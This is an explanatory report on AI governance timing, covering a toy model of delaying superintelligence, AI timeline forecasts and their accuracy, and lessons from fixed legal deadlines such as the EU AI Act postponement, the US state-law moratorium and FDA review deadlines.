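A simpler model leaves out longevity and asks only how to avoid catastrophe. Its numbers are invented. Suppose superintelligence built today would have a 40 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe, and safety work halves that risk every five years. Meanwhile, other catastrophes have a 1 per cent chance of striking each year until superintelligence arrives and, if all goes well, prevents them. After a delay of T years:

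chance of avoiding both = (1 − 0.4 × 2^(−T/5)) × 0.99^T

In the first year, waiting cuts the AI risk by about five percentage points and adds one point of risk from other catastrophes, so it is clearly worthwhile. By year 13 the AI risk is below 7 per cent, and another year would cut it by less than the one point of other risk it adds, so the best delay is about 13 years. If the risk of other catastrophes is 3 per cent a year, the best delay is about six years.

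| Delay | Chance of avoiding both, other risks 1% a year | Chance of avoiding both, other risks 3% a year |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 60% |
| 6 years | 78% | 69% |
| 13 years | 82% | 63% |
| 20 years | 80% | 53% |
| 30 years | 74% | 40% |

The best delay moves just as much when other inputs change. Each row below makes one change to the version with other risks at 1 per cent a year:

| Change | Best delay |
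|---|---|
| Other catastrophes strike at 0.1% a year | 29 years |
| AI risk starts at 10% | 3 years |
| AI risk halves every 2 years | 8 years |
| AI risk halves every 20 years | 17 years |
| AI risk halves every 50 years | None |
| The agreement has a 5% chance of collapsing each year, and rivals then build superintelligence at 40% risk | 7 years |

This model could therefore support a wait of five years or 25, depending on the inputs, which nobody has measured. The 40 per cent is an opinion, because no one has built a superintelligence and there are no failures to count. The halving time is even harder to establish, because researchers would have to know how much each year of work had reduced a risk they could not observe. Even the figure for other catastrophes depends on what counts as one, and would be much lower for human extinction than for a list that includes any nuclear war.

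In *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, Binder (2021) analysed the same trade-off and called any estimate of the optimal risk "necessarily very speculative". He was surprised by how easily a risk of a few per cent could be a rational gamble for humanity.

The exact year matters less than the debate over 2040 might suggest. In the 1 per cent version, any delay between 10 and 17 years comes within one percentage point of the best result. Waiting 13 years would also be better than going ahead at once even if the risk of other catastrophes were 3 per cent a year, but only if people used the time to reduce AI risk quickly enough. If AI risk halved only every 50 years, with the same 3 per cent risk from other catastrophes, waiting 13 years would lower the chance of avoiding both from 60 per cent to about 45 per cent.

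## What forecasts of AI progress imply for the length of a plan

A safeguard against advanced AI has to be working before the AI arrives, so the time a plan can take depends on when that will be. Forecasters disagree about the date by decades, and some have changed their minds several times in two years. A planner can still use their forecasts to estimate how likely each measure is to be ready in time, without choosing a single arrival year.

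### Where forecasts stand

Some of the earliest dates come from *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), which the AI Futures Project published in November. Lifland, Halstead and their colleagues all think a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 unless someone deliberately slows development. This is roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on AI alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. They also give a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI will be better than top human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

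Their main reason was METR's estimate that the pace of AI progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled, mostly because AI was helping with the research. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model had put the chance of such a large AI-driven speed-up by November at under 4 per cent. They checked their conclusion by extending several trends, which gave dates for the superhuman researcher from early 2027 to mid-2028. Several of those trends rely on data from Anthropic, which makes the agreement less reassuring.

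Most experts surveyed in April and May expected a much longer wait for artificial general intelligence (AGI). The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) asked when most of its panel would agree that AGI exists. Its definition requires a commercial system that outperforms nine in ten professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90 per cent of their useful tasks. The system must cost no more than five times as much to run as human labour.

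The median expert put the chance of AGI before 2100 at 80 per cent. If it does arrive by then, the experts' median year was 2050, with a 25 per cent chance by 2039 and a 75 per cent chance by 2065. Superforecasters, who have strong records in predicting world events, gave a median of 2047. Allowing for the 20 per cent chance that AGI doesn't arrive this century, the experts' figures imply a chance of about 20 per cent by 2039, 40 per cent by 2050 and 50 per cent by the late 2050s.

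Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, by the philosopher Toby Ord, falls between these forecasts. Ord's milestone is AI that is doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress and could take over the world if it had the wrong goals. His median is 2038, but his 80 per cent interval runs from 3 to 100 years away. Ord thinks such a wide range is right when well-informed people keep disagreeing, because anyone with a narrow range must assume that nearly all the others are wrong.

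These milestones differ, and the choice of definition can move a date by decades. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report from the research organisation RAND, cites a 2023 survey of AI researchers in which the median year was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task, but 2116 for the full automation of labour. The Forecasting Research Institute's milestone is also later than the AI Futures Project's, partly because the system must be affordable and most of the panel must recognise it. Definitions don't explain all the disagreement, as Sarma and colleagues note that people with similar training still reach very different conclusions from the same data.

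### Dates that moved later, then earlier

Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, two of the November authors, have for years published their median forecast dates. The table gives their dates for AI that can match or beat the best human experts at nearly every kind of mental work. The figures up to January 2026 come from the AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026). The last row applies a shift of about a year and a half reported in the project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026).

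| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| July–August 2025 | End of 2029 | 2033 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| April 2026 | About mid-2029 | About mid-2033 |

In 2025 the dates moved later, partly because the authors corrected and then replaced their model. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), the replacement, put the full automation of coding three to five years later than the old model had, largely because they now expected AI to speed up AI research less before that point. In early 2026 coding agents improved faster than they had expected, and they moved their dates earlier again. In November, the evidence that changed their minds most was about how much AI was speeding up research, an estimate they had lowered a year before.

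Suppose a ministry had adopted Lifland's median as its target date in January 2026 and begun an eight-year programme due to finish a year before that date. By November, Lifland saw at least a 35 per cent chance that the AI would arrive before the end of the programme's second year. Moving the target whenever the median moved would have been no better, because the ministry would have repeatedly pushed its deadline back during 2025 and then had to bring it forward again in 2026.

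The rest of the distribution was a better guide than its median. According to Ord, Kokotajlo's median in early 2026 was 2030, but he also saw a 27 per cent chance of arrival by 2028 and a 10 per cent chance that it would take more than 25 years. A planner who had prepared for both an early and a late arrival would have had less to change in November.

Press reports made the forecasts look even less stable than they were. *AI 2027* took its name from the year its authors then considered most likely, which was earlier than their medians. Several newspapers later compared that year with a new median and reported the whole difference as a change of mind.

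In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* also clarified that the forecasts assume AI advances as fast as is technically feasible. A government considering whether to slow AI down should therefore read them as forecasts of what happens if it does nothing.

### How recent forecasts have done

Epoch AI scored 421 people's forecasts of the state of AI at the end of 2025. Most of the forecasters had worked in or studied AI, and half of the group expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030.

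| Measure at the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics problems | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified, repairs to real software | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld, simple tasks on a computer | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench, professional hacking competitions | 62% | 82% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
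| Americans who named technology as the country's most important problem | 2% | 0.6% |

The forecasters predicted benchmark results fairly well, but revenue grew to nearly twice what they had forecast, and they expected much more public concern than there was. They also gave only a 30 per cent chance that OpenAI would raise its risk rating for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons to "high", which it did. People who expected human-level machines by 2030 scored about as well as people who expected them later, so a good record over one year doesn't show a planner whose long-range forecast to trust.

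The AI Futures Project has also checked its own scenario, *AI 2027*. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress in 2025 ran at about 65 per cent of the scenario's pace. With more data, they raised this to about 75 per cent in July 2026, and in August the project put it at 70 to 90 per cent. Progress this much slower would delay the scenario's events by months or a couple of years. At 65 per cent of the pace, the transition from automated coding to superintelligence, which the scenario placed in 2027, would run from late 2027 to mid-2029.

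Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, reviewed about 18 months of forecasts, including his own, and found that most underestimated progress. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated it most, and AI experts did somewhat better. Leaders of AI companies were mostly a little too optimistic. Someone who expected what these leaders promised in six months to take six to 18 months would have done quite well.

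Forecasters made their largest errors on mathematics. In December 2024, the median forecast among more than 1,000 AI researchers was that AI would not until about 2054 solve an open problem as hard as the Millennium Prize problems, each of which carries a million-dollar prize. OpenAI announced an AI solution to one of them in September 2026. Todd, who had been more optimistic than most, had given such a result a 7 per cent chance by the end of 2027.

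Forecasters were more accurate about AI's economic effects than about its capabilities. Most had expected no large effect on national output or employment by now, and Todd agrees that there has been none. Their record is therefore a reason to expect new capabilities earlier than forecast, but we can infer much less from it about when AI will transform society.

The track record of AI forecasts covers only a year or two. Nobody can yet score a forecast for 2050, and a period of unusually fast progress will make forecasters who expect slower progress look bad even if they prove right in the long run. Still, the experts who gave late dates have underestimated progress on nearer-term questions. In the Forecasting Research Institute's survey, the median expert predicted that by the end of 2026 AI would complete software tasks that take a person 3.4 hours, with 80 per cent success. METR reported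 a model at 3 hours and 6 minutes before the survey closed. A cautious planner should treat these experts' dates as near the late end of what is plausible.

### The chance of being ready in time

If a measure has a lead time of L years and work starts today, then:

chance of being ready = 1 − chance that the milestone arrives within L years

This is the reasoning behind Mosca's inequality, with a probability distribution in place of a single guess about when the threat will arrive. The table applies it to three forecasts from 2026. Each forecast gives only some points on its curve, so values between them are estimated using straight lines, and the table's figures are rounded to the nearest 5 per cent.

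| Forecast | Milestone | 2-year lead time | 5-year lead time | 10-year lead time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo, early 2026 | AI matches top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | 80% | 50% | 25% |
| Ord | AI could take over the world and doubles the rate of progress | 95% | 80% | 55% |
| Forecasting Research Institute's experts | Most of the panel agrees that affordable AGI exists | 95% | 90% | 85% |

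The first reports under the Illinois audit requirement will come about two years after the governor's signature. Ord allows five years for a book to be planned, published and influential, and a new research field can take ten. The forecasts differ little on whether the shortest of these projects would be finished before transformative AI arrives, and they differ most on the longest. A legislature can therefore go ahead with a measure that takes two years without first settling which forecast is right.

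Kokotajlo's row is already out of date. Lifland and colleagues wrote their new forecast fourteen months before the start of 2028. It implies that a measure begun then and taking fourteen months to prepare would have a 35 to 65 per cent chance of being ready in time, and that one taking two years would have a lower chance. If they are right, even the Illinois reports may come too late.

A measure with a low chance of being ready in time can still be worthwhile, but its benefit must be larger. If a late measure is worthless, a ten-year project with a 25 per cent chance of being ready must promise a benefit of at least four times its cost. With an 85 per cent chance, 1.2 times is enough. Many measures, such as training inspectors, would keep some value after the milestone, so these thresholds are somewhat high for them.

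By the same figures, postponing a five-year measure by a year lowers the chance that it will be ready in time by six or seven percentage points on Kokotajlo's forecast, about four on Ord's, and only one or two on the experts'. If either of the two earlier forecasts is right, the delay is therefore worthwhile only if the government learns something substantial from the extra year.

Each measure in a plan should also have a milestone that suits it. Lifland and colleagues think China could probably steal the method for training a superhuman AI researcher, so a company that wants to keep its most capable models from thieves needs better security before it builds one. Sarma and colleagues suggest that workforce policy, by contrast, can respond to job losses as they appear, so its deadline depends on how quickly employers adopt AI. A single AI deadline for a whole national plan would be too late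 for security or needlessly early for retraining.

### The ten-year bar on state laws

In 2025, Congress considered barring American states from regulating AI for ten years. The House of Representatives passed the ban as part of a large budget bill. According to Inside Privacy's *Senate Nixes State AI Enforcement Moratorium for Now*, senators rewrote it to satisfy their rules on budget bills, requiring states to observe a "temporary pause" to stay eligible for extra broadband funding. Senators Ted Cruz and Marsha Blackburn then agreed to shorten the period to five years and exempt some state laws, but the deal collapsed. On 1 July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban from the bill.

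The bar would have imposed a very long lead time on the states, because a state that wanted a new rule would have had to wait until 2035 and then allow time for preparation. The table uses the same forecasts from 2026 to show the chance that each forecaster's milestone would arrive before a bar ended. It includes a three-year bar that members of the House proposed in June 2026, treated as if it had begun immediately.

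| Length of bar | End | Kokotajlo, early 2026 | Ord | Forecasting Research Institute's experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | July 2035 | 70% | 40% | 15% |
| 5 years | July 2030 | 45% | 15% | 5% |
| 3 years | June 2029 | 35% | 10% | 5% |

On Ord's forecast, there was a 40 per cent chance that the ten-year bar would still be in force when AI became able to take over the world. At the time of the vote, Kokotajlo's and Lifland's median forecasts were both before 2035. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, made the same objection. In an article quoted in the Senate Commerce Committee's *10 Organizations, 10 Different Reasons to Oppose the 10-Year AI Moratorium*, he wrote that AI could change the world within two years and that "in 10 years, all bets are off".

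The vote does not show that senators shared these timelines. In the Senate Commerce Committee's *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote*, Senator Maria Cantwell defended existing state consumer protection laws and gave robocalls and deepfakes as examples. Many governors and state officials also objected to losing the power to regulate AI, as they might have objected to losing the power to regulate anything else.

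The best reply to the calculation is that Congress could have repealed the bar early. But the states would have had to wait for Congress, and Amodei also complained that there was no federal plan to rely on in the meantime. So what Congress requires of developers during a bar matters as well as how long the bar lasts.

The June 2026 proposal partly addresses this complaint. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a draft bill that would override only state laws on developing AI models, leaving states free to regulate their use. It would also require large developers to publish how they assess and manage catastrophic risks, with penalties of up to $1 million a day. According to a document from one sponsor's office, the bill would "federalize" the safety laws of California, New York and Illinois, though those states' attorneys general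 could still enforce the federal standards.

Brad Carson, a former congressman who leads the campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation, objects that the bill would turn the present minimum into a maximum and stop states from dealing with new harms. The forecasts somewhat support his objection, even for a three-year bar. If the bar ran from 2027 to 2030, AI may well have passed top human experts before it ended, according to the November forecasts. A shorter bar reduces the damage from a weak federal standard, but it doesn't ensure that the standard is good enough while the bar lasts. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that a Senate draft in September would also override state AI laws, but would give the federal government power to block unsafe models.

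### Early arrival or slow projects

Governments and funders also have to divide their effort between measures for an early arrival of AI and measures that would help only if it arrives later. Cotton-Barratt (2015) argued in *Allocating risk mitigation across time* that early arrival should get a larger share of effort than its probability alone would suggest, because fewer people will have had time to work on the problem by then.

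His argument depends on diminishing returns. When nobody knows how hard a problem is, he expects each doubling of the total work to add about the same chance of solving it. One extra year of research then adds ten times as much to a problem that will receive 100 researcher-years in all as to one that will receive 1,000. This gives:

value of early work ÷ value of late work = (chance of early arrival ÷ chance of late arrival) × (usefulness of today's work for early arrival ÷ its usefulness for late arrival) × (total work if late ÷ total work if early)

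Cotton-Barratt defined early arrival as within 20 years and late arrival as 20 to 70 years away. He asked a few colleagues at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute to estimate each ratio, and the medians were 0.22, 1.5 and 10. Their product is 3.3, so by these estimates work on early arrival was about three times as valuable as work on late arrival, even though the colleagues thought early arrival much less likely.

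He also built a model that favours work aimed at a late arrival. In this model, work done today attracts more people and the field keeps growing. A late arrival leaves more time for that growth, which makes work aimed at it about one and a half times as valuable. He thought the truth was somewhere between the two models. The estimates were also very rough. His colleagues' figures for the last ratio ranged from 1.4 to 30, and replacing 10 with 1.4 makes work aimed at a late arrival more valuable in the first model too.

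The first model can be updated by taking "early" to mean within five years and assuming that today's work is equally useful in both cases. Late arrival is four times as likely as early arrival on Ord's forecast, so early work is more valuable if a late arrival would allow more than four times as much work in total. The threshold is about nine times on the Forecasting Research Institute's figures, and any increase is enough on Kokotajlo's forecast from early 2026. Ord recalls that AI governance was barely a field ten years ago and now has hundreds of practitioners. If it keeps growing at a similar rate, a late arrival could allow enough work to pass all of these thresholds.

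Funders also have to decide how far ahead to plan. *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*, from the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group, concludes that funders should probably be spending more now.

Ord agrees that governments, academics and civil society should do more to prepare for transformative AI arriving early. But he thinks specialists in AI risk may be betting on an early arrival rather than just hedging against it. Slow projects can grow for years and eventually achieve far more than quick ones. For example, Ord and the philosopher William MacAskill founded Giving What We Can in 2009, and more than 10,000 people have since joined and pledged part of their income to charity. Ord once decided against writing another book about risk because AI seemed too close. He now thinks this was a mistake, since a one-in-five chance of being too late would have left the book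 with 80 per cent of its expected value.

Successful projects are easier to remember than failed ones, so these examples probably overstate what slow work usually achieves. But Ord's argument doesn't depend on slow work succeeding every time. He guesses that if someone's best option would take five to ten years to produce results, it would still be their best option about half the time after allowing for AI timelines. His reason is that the best option is often several times better than the next.

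One reply is that work for short timelines transfers better to long ones than the reverse. A safeguard ready in 2028 may still be useful in 2038, but one ready in 2036 is too late if it is needed in 2028. Similarly, Sarma and colleagues say that in national security planning, preparing for harder scenarios often yields tools that also work in easier ones.

A simple comparison shows how much this matters. Suppose a quick measure takes two years and a slow one takes ten, at the same cost. The quick measure is worth 1 if AI arrives between two and ten years from now. If AI arrives later than that, the quick measure keeps a fraction t of its value, and the slow measure is worth m. The slow measure is the better choice when:

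m > (chance of arrival in 2 to 10 years ÷ chance of arrival after 10 years) + t

| Forecast | Quick measure keeps no value (t = 0) | Keeps half (t = 0.5) | Keeps all (t = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo, early 2026 | 2.2 | 2.7 | 3.2 |
| Ord | 0.7 | 1.2 | 1.7 |
| Forecasting Research Institute's experts | 0.1 | 0.6 | 1.1 |

Each figure is how many times as valuable as the quick measure the slow one must be to be worth choosing. Perfect transfer raises that figure by only 1, so the reply can change the choice in close cases but cannot rule out a slow project worth five times as much as the quick one. The November forecasts would raise the figures further because they give a late arrival a lower probability. A large government can also pay for both measures, and diminishing returns are a good reason to do so.

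Ord points out that there were no large language models nine years before he wrote, and that by 2035 there may be different leading companies and a different geopolitical order. A rule written closely around today's systems could be useless by then. For instance, the computing threshold in the Illinois act would not cover a dangerous model that someone had learned to train with much less computing power.

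Some measures designed for the early arrival of transformative AI could do harm if it arrives later. American controls on exports of advanced chips may slow China's AI companies for a few years, but Ord warns that by 2035 China would have had 13 years to build its own chip industry and might have pulled ahead. Repeated warnings that AI is about to transform the world could also do harm if the change takes longer, because people may stop listening before it happens. Cotton-Barratt saw this danger in 2015, though he thought people could guard against it. Officials can reduce it by presenting early arrival as a serious possibility rather than a prediction, and by attaching a sunset clause to measures that make sense only if transformative AI comes soon.

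## What happens to fixed dates in practice

A target date is useful only if people meet it or at least work faster because of it, and it can do harm if they cut corners to finish on time. The evidence from American agencies, European law, drug reviews and international goals is mixed. People sometimes work faster towards a date they still miss, and a date they nearly always meet can lead them to make worse decisions.

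### How often American agencies meet their deadlines

Congress often orders a federal agency to issue a rule by a certain date. The R Street Institute's *Federal agencies missed half their congressional deadlines* reports that agencies missed more than 1,400 of these deadlines between 1995 and 2014, about half of the total. The count comes from Scott Atherley, a researcher at a Washington think tank, who used data from the White House budget office. According to the institute's summary, his main explanations are that Congress sets unrealistic dates and that agencies face no consequences for missing them. Congress cannot in practice sue a late agency, and often nobody else has the legal right to.

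Agencies met almost 80 per cent of the deadlines that courts set. Atherley thinks agencies prioritize these deadlines, partly because the groups that sued watch for delays. Court deadlines may also be more realistic, because judges usually set them after the agency has explained how much work remains. The comparison can't separate the two explanations.

Governments sometimes postpone fixed dates by many years. In 2005 Congress passed the REAL ID Act, which set security standards for the driving licences that Americans use to board domestic flights. By 2024 the government had postponed enforcement to May 2025, 17 years after the first compliance deadline (Sylvester, 2024, *Compelling Compliance*).

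Agencies meet only half of their deadlines, but without a deadline they might never issue a rule. Yackee and Yackee (2019) linked federal statutes to forty years of agency rules and found that agencies often issued no binding rule after Congress authorised one. To judge what deadlines achieve, a researcher would need to compare similar rules with and without them. Atherley's count shows only that an official date is a poor forecast of when a rule will appear.

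### How the EU's high-risk AI rules lost their first date

The AI Act's strictest requirements apply to "high-risk" AI systems, which could seriously harm people's health, safety or fundamental rights. The Act originally set these requirements to apply from 2 August 2026 for a list of uses that includes hiring, law enforcement and critical infrastructure, and from 2 August 2027 for AI built into products already covered by EU safety law, such as lifts and medical devices.

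Companies were supposed to have harmonised standards by then. These are technical documents that describe how to meet the law's general requirements in engineering practice. Once the European Commission cites a standard in the EU's Official Journal, a company that follows it is presumed to comply with the legal requirements it covers. Companies can comply without a standard, but they must work out for themselves what the law requires, and a regulator may disagree.

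The Commission had asked for the standards by April 2025. In October 2025, the two organisations writing them were still aiming for the last quarter of 2026, according to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025). The first high-risk rules would have taken effect before their standards existed. Legislators had set the date by which companies had to comply, but they did not control how long it would take to write the standards companies needed to do so.

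Governments were late too. Several countries had not named the bodies that would enforce the Act. According to Digital Watch's *Commission delays high risk AI guidance*, the Commission missed its 2 February 2026 deadline for guidance on which systems count as high-risk, its second missed deadline.

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a trigger with long-stop dates. The trigger would be a Commission decision confirming that enough support was available, in the form of standards, common specifications or Commission guidelines. The rules would start 6 months after the decision for the listed uses and 12 months after it for AI in products. If the Commission never issued the decision, the rules would start on the long-stop dates.

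| Version | Listed high-risk uses | AI in regulated products |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, 2024 | 2 August 2026 | 2 August 2027 |
| Commission proposal, November 2025 | 6 months after confirmation, or 2 December 2027 if earlier | 12 months after confirmation, or 2 August 2028 if earlier |
| Final law, July 2026 | 2 December 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

The trigger could only make the rules start earlier than the long-stop dates. If the Commission had confirmed on 1 January 2027 that support was ready, the rules for hiring software would have started on 1 July, five months before the long-stop. A decision after 2 June 2027 would not have made them start any earlier.

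### Why Parliament and the Council chose fixed dates

Businesses disagreed about whether the start date should depend on standards being ready, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI* (Niestadt, 2026), a briefing by the European Parliament's research service. SME United, which represents small firms, wanted the start linked to standards and official guidance because its members need to be able to rely on them. Telecoms companies wanted the start to come a full year after the standards were in place. CCIA Europe, whose members include Amazon, Apple and Google, preferred fixed dates. Consumer and civil rights groups objected to the delay itself.

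Parliament's two lead negotiators, Arba Kokalari and Michael McNamara, accepted the need to delay the rules but wanted the dates written into the law. *Leading EU lawmakers push for fixed AI Act deadlines* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that they wanted to remove the Commission's discretion to bring the rules forward. Their committee report argued that companies needed legal certainty and predictability, according to the trade publication PPC Land. CADE's *EU’s Digital Omnibus proposes major delay to AI Act high-risk rules* had made a similar point about the proposal, calling the start date a "moving target" for businesses.

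This is a good objection to the trigger as the Commission designed it. Companies could have had as little as six months' notice, whereas the final law gave them more than sixteen. The Commission would also have decided whether support was sufficient, and the proposal set no test for this, such as a minimum number of published standards. Since the Commission was writing some of the guidance, it would have been assessing its own work.

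The Council, which represents the member states' governments, adopted fixed dates as its negotiating position on 13 March 2026. The European Parliament's committees backed fixed dates on 18 March by 101 votes to 9, with 8 abstentions, and the full Parliament did so on 26 March by 569 votes to 45, with 23 abstentions. Parliament's press release *Artificial Intelligence Act* again gives predictability and legal certainty as the reason.

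Parliament approved the final text on 16 June by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions. The same law also changed the rules for machinery and banned apps that create fake nude images of real people, so the fall in support doesn't show that members had changed their minds about the dates. In the European Parliament's *AI Act*, one of the two negotiators, Kokalari, described the result as "pressing the pause button" and cutting red tape, while the other, McNamara, stressed legal certainty and keeping the Act's structure intact.

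The Council of the EU approved the law on 29 June and announced the fixed timeline in *Artificial Intelligence*. The law came into force on 27 July, six days before the old date.

When legislators rejected the condition, they fixed the rules to start on the latest dates in the Commission's proposal. The rules therefore cannot start early, even if every standard is ready by the spring of 2027. Legislators rarely mentioned this drawback. A law could have given companies certainty and still allowed an earlier start, for example by requiring a year's notice of any decision to bring the rules forward.

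### What the AI Act case shows so far

Without the postponement, the rules would have started before most of the supporting standards were ready. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced the first standard for the Act in July. That standard covers quality management, meaning how a company organises and documents its work on AI. According to Digital Policy Alert, the Commission's decision citing it took effect on 14 October, so no standard would have had legal force on 2 August, when the rules were due to start. Standards on risk management, cybersecurity and logging were still to come.

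The original date changed behaviour even though nobody met it. In October 2025 the standards organisations set up a small group of experts to finish the six most delayed drafts. To save time, they also agreed to skip the final formal vote on a standard if the public consultation went well, and to deal with any remaining comments in the next version. The law firm CMS reports that several members of the technical committee warned that these shortcuts could undermine consensus and have serious unintended consequences. It is too early to tell whether the shortcuts have made the standards worse.

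The date also hurried the legislators. The postponement took about eight months from proposal to publication. When Parliament passed the AI law, it was still working on two companion proposals, on data law and digital wallets for businesses, that the Commission had published on the same day. Those proposals raise different issues, so the date may not explain the whole difference in speed. The industry association DIGITALEUROPE's *AI omnibus a necessary pause to enable real simplification* (2026) complained that "artificial time pressure" was distorting the debate, and wanted the dates settled first so that legislators could examine the rest of the Act properly.

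The postponement's effect on companies is harder to judge. The Commission estimated that changing the timetable would save businesses between €68 million and €204 million. That figure covers administrative costs, not any harm to people during the extra months, and the Commission did no separate impact assessment because it considered its amendments technical. Companies that had prepared for August 2026 gained nothing by being on time, and their competitors now have a reason to doubt the next date. This is the problem of time inconsistency. In its simplest version, unprepared companies force the government to delay, but here public bodies and standards writers were unprepared too.

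The delay also gave developers sixteen more months to launch systems that will be exempt from the rules. Under *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), a company that has sold at least one unit of a high-risk system before the rules start can keep selling that type and model without meeting the new requirements, as long as the design stays the same. A hiring tool launched on 1 December 2027 would therefore be exempt until its developer made a significant change, while an identical tool launched a day later would have to comply at once. This gives developers an incentive to launch early, and perhaps to put off improvements that would end the exemption.

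Legislators tried to prevent a second delay by telling the Commission to have support ready "in due time", but this instruction is in the law's introductory recitals and carries no penalty for being late. Some tasks with fixed deadlines leave little slack. The Commission's guidance on how companies should monitor their systems after sale is due by 2 September 2027, only three months before the first high-risk rules apply.

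Nobody can yet know whether the new dates will hold, or whether companies will prepare better for them than they would have for a conditional start. Parliament and the Council never tried the conditional start, so the case offers no evidence that it would have failed. The clearest lesson is that a legislature that makes a duty depend on a standard needs realistic dates for both, and a plan in case the standard is late.

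The same law's ban on apps that create fake nude images took effect on schedule on 2 December 2026, although it was not in the Commission's original proposal. Companies could comply with it without waiting for a harmonised standard.

### Drug approvals just before a deadline

Atherley's count leaves out what agencies do to meet their deadlines. The best-known evidence comes from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides whether companies may sell new medicines in the United States. Under a 1992 law, drug companies pay fees towards the cost of reviews, and the agency commits to deciding on most applications within a set time, initially 12 months for ordinary drugs and 6 months for priority ones. The agency has usually met these goals, and has good reason to, because Congress must renew the fees every five years.

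Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn (2008), in *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems*, studied the timing of new drug approvals from 1950 to 2005. After review deadlines took effect, approvals bunched in the weeks just before them. Among drugs submitted since January 1993, the researchers then compared those approved in the two months before a deadline with those approved at other times.

| Later problem | Odds for drugs approved just before a deadline, relative to others | 95% confidence interval |
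|---|---|---|
| Withdrawal for safety reasons | 5.5 times | 1.3 to 27.8 |
| New "black-box" warning, the most serious kind | 4.4 times | 1.2 to 20.5 |
| Manufacturer stopped selling at least one form of the drug | 3.3 times | 1.5 to 7.5 |

The intervals are very wide because few drugs run into such trouble. FDA staff also disputed the data, replying in the same journal that the study contained errors and that the agency's own records did not support its conclusion. Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn corrected their data and stood by the main finding. The figures in the table come from the original article, before these corrections, so they are best read as a sign of the effect's direction, not its size.

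In *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (2012), Carpenter and three other colleagues again found that approvals piled up before deadlines and that drugs approved then had more safety problems later. Evidence from the FDA's advisory committees suggested that this may be because deadlines cut short the last stage of discussion.

Neither study was an experiment, and a drug with ambiguous trial results may both keep reviewers busy until the deadline and be more likely to cause harm, whenever it is approved. Counting safety problems also leaves out the benefit of faster reviews to patients who need a new medicine. Still, the bunching is hard to explain without the deadlines, and some reviewers may well have used more time if they had had it. The FDA could meet a deadline by rejecting a drug or asking for more data, so the law did not force it to approve one.

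An AI regulator that had to approve or refuse a model within a fixed number of days would face a similar temptation. To detect the problem, somebody would have to check how the models it approved just before the deadline turned out, because a count of on-time decisions would not reveal it.

### Distant goals and the 2035 car rule

A deadline for one decision gives a particular official something to finish. The United Nations' Sustainable Development Goals are much broader. In 2015 governments agreed on 17 goals, including ending extreme poverty and hunger, and on 169 narrower targets under them, most due by 2030. No court or regulator can penalise a country that falls short.

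*Scientific evidence on the political impact of the Sustainable Development Goals* (Biermann, Hickmann, Sénit and colleagues, 2022) reviewed more than 3,000 studies published between 2016 and April 2021. It found that the goals had changed how governments and organisations talk about development, but that new laws or budgets traceable to them were rare. The review may have missed slower effects, because it stopped nine years before the target date and nobody can observe a world without the goals. But a government that intends to meet a 2030 target usually has to change its spending well before 2030, and the review found little sign of that.

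In its *Sustainable Development Goals Report 2025*, the UN judged that 35 per cent of the targets it could assess were on track or making moderate progress, while 18 per cent had gone backwards since 2015. The pandemic and several wars account for some of this, so the figures show the shortfall more clearly than the effect of setting a date.

The EU's rule for new cars has much stronger enforcement. A 2023 law requires the average carbon dioxide emissions of new cars to fall by 55 per cent from 2021 levels by 2030 and by 100 per cent by 2035, which would in effect end sales of new petrol and diesel cars. Manufacturers that miss a target pay €95 per gram per kilometre over the limit for each car they register.

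In December 2025 the Commission proposed to lower the 2035 requirement to a 90 per cent cut. Carmakers would offset the remaining emissions with credits for low-carbon European steel and cleaner fuels, and could keep selling some cars with combustion engines. The proposal kept the date but weakened the target, whereas Britain had kept its 2050 date and raised its target to net zero. The European Parliament and the Council both had to agree for the change to become law.

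The proposal came about nine years before the target date, but less than three years after the law passed. Several governments and many manufacturers had pressed for it because electric cars were selling more slowly than they had expected. Others had already invested in reliance on the 2035 date. In September 2025, more than 150 executives from the electric vehicle industry, including those of Volvo Cars and Polestar, signed a letter asking the Commission to keep the rule unchanged.

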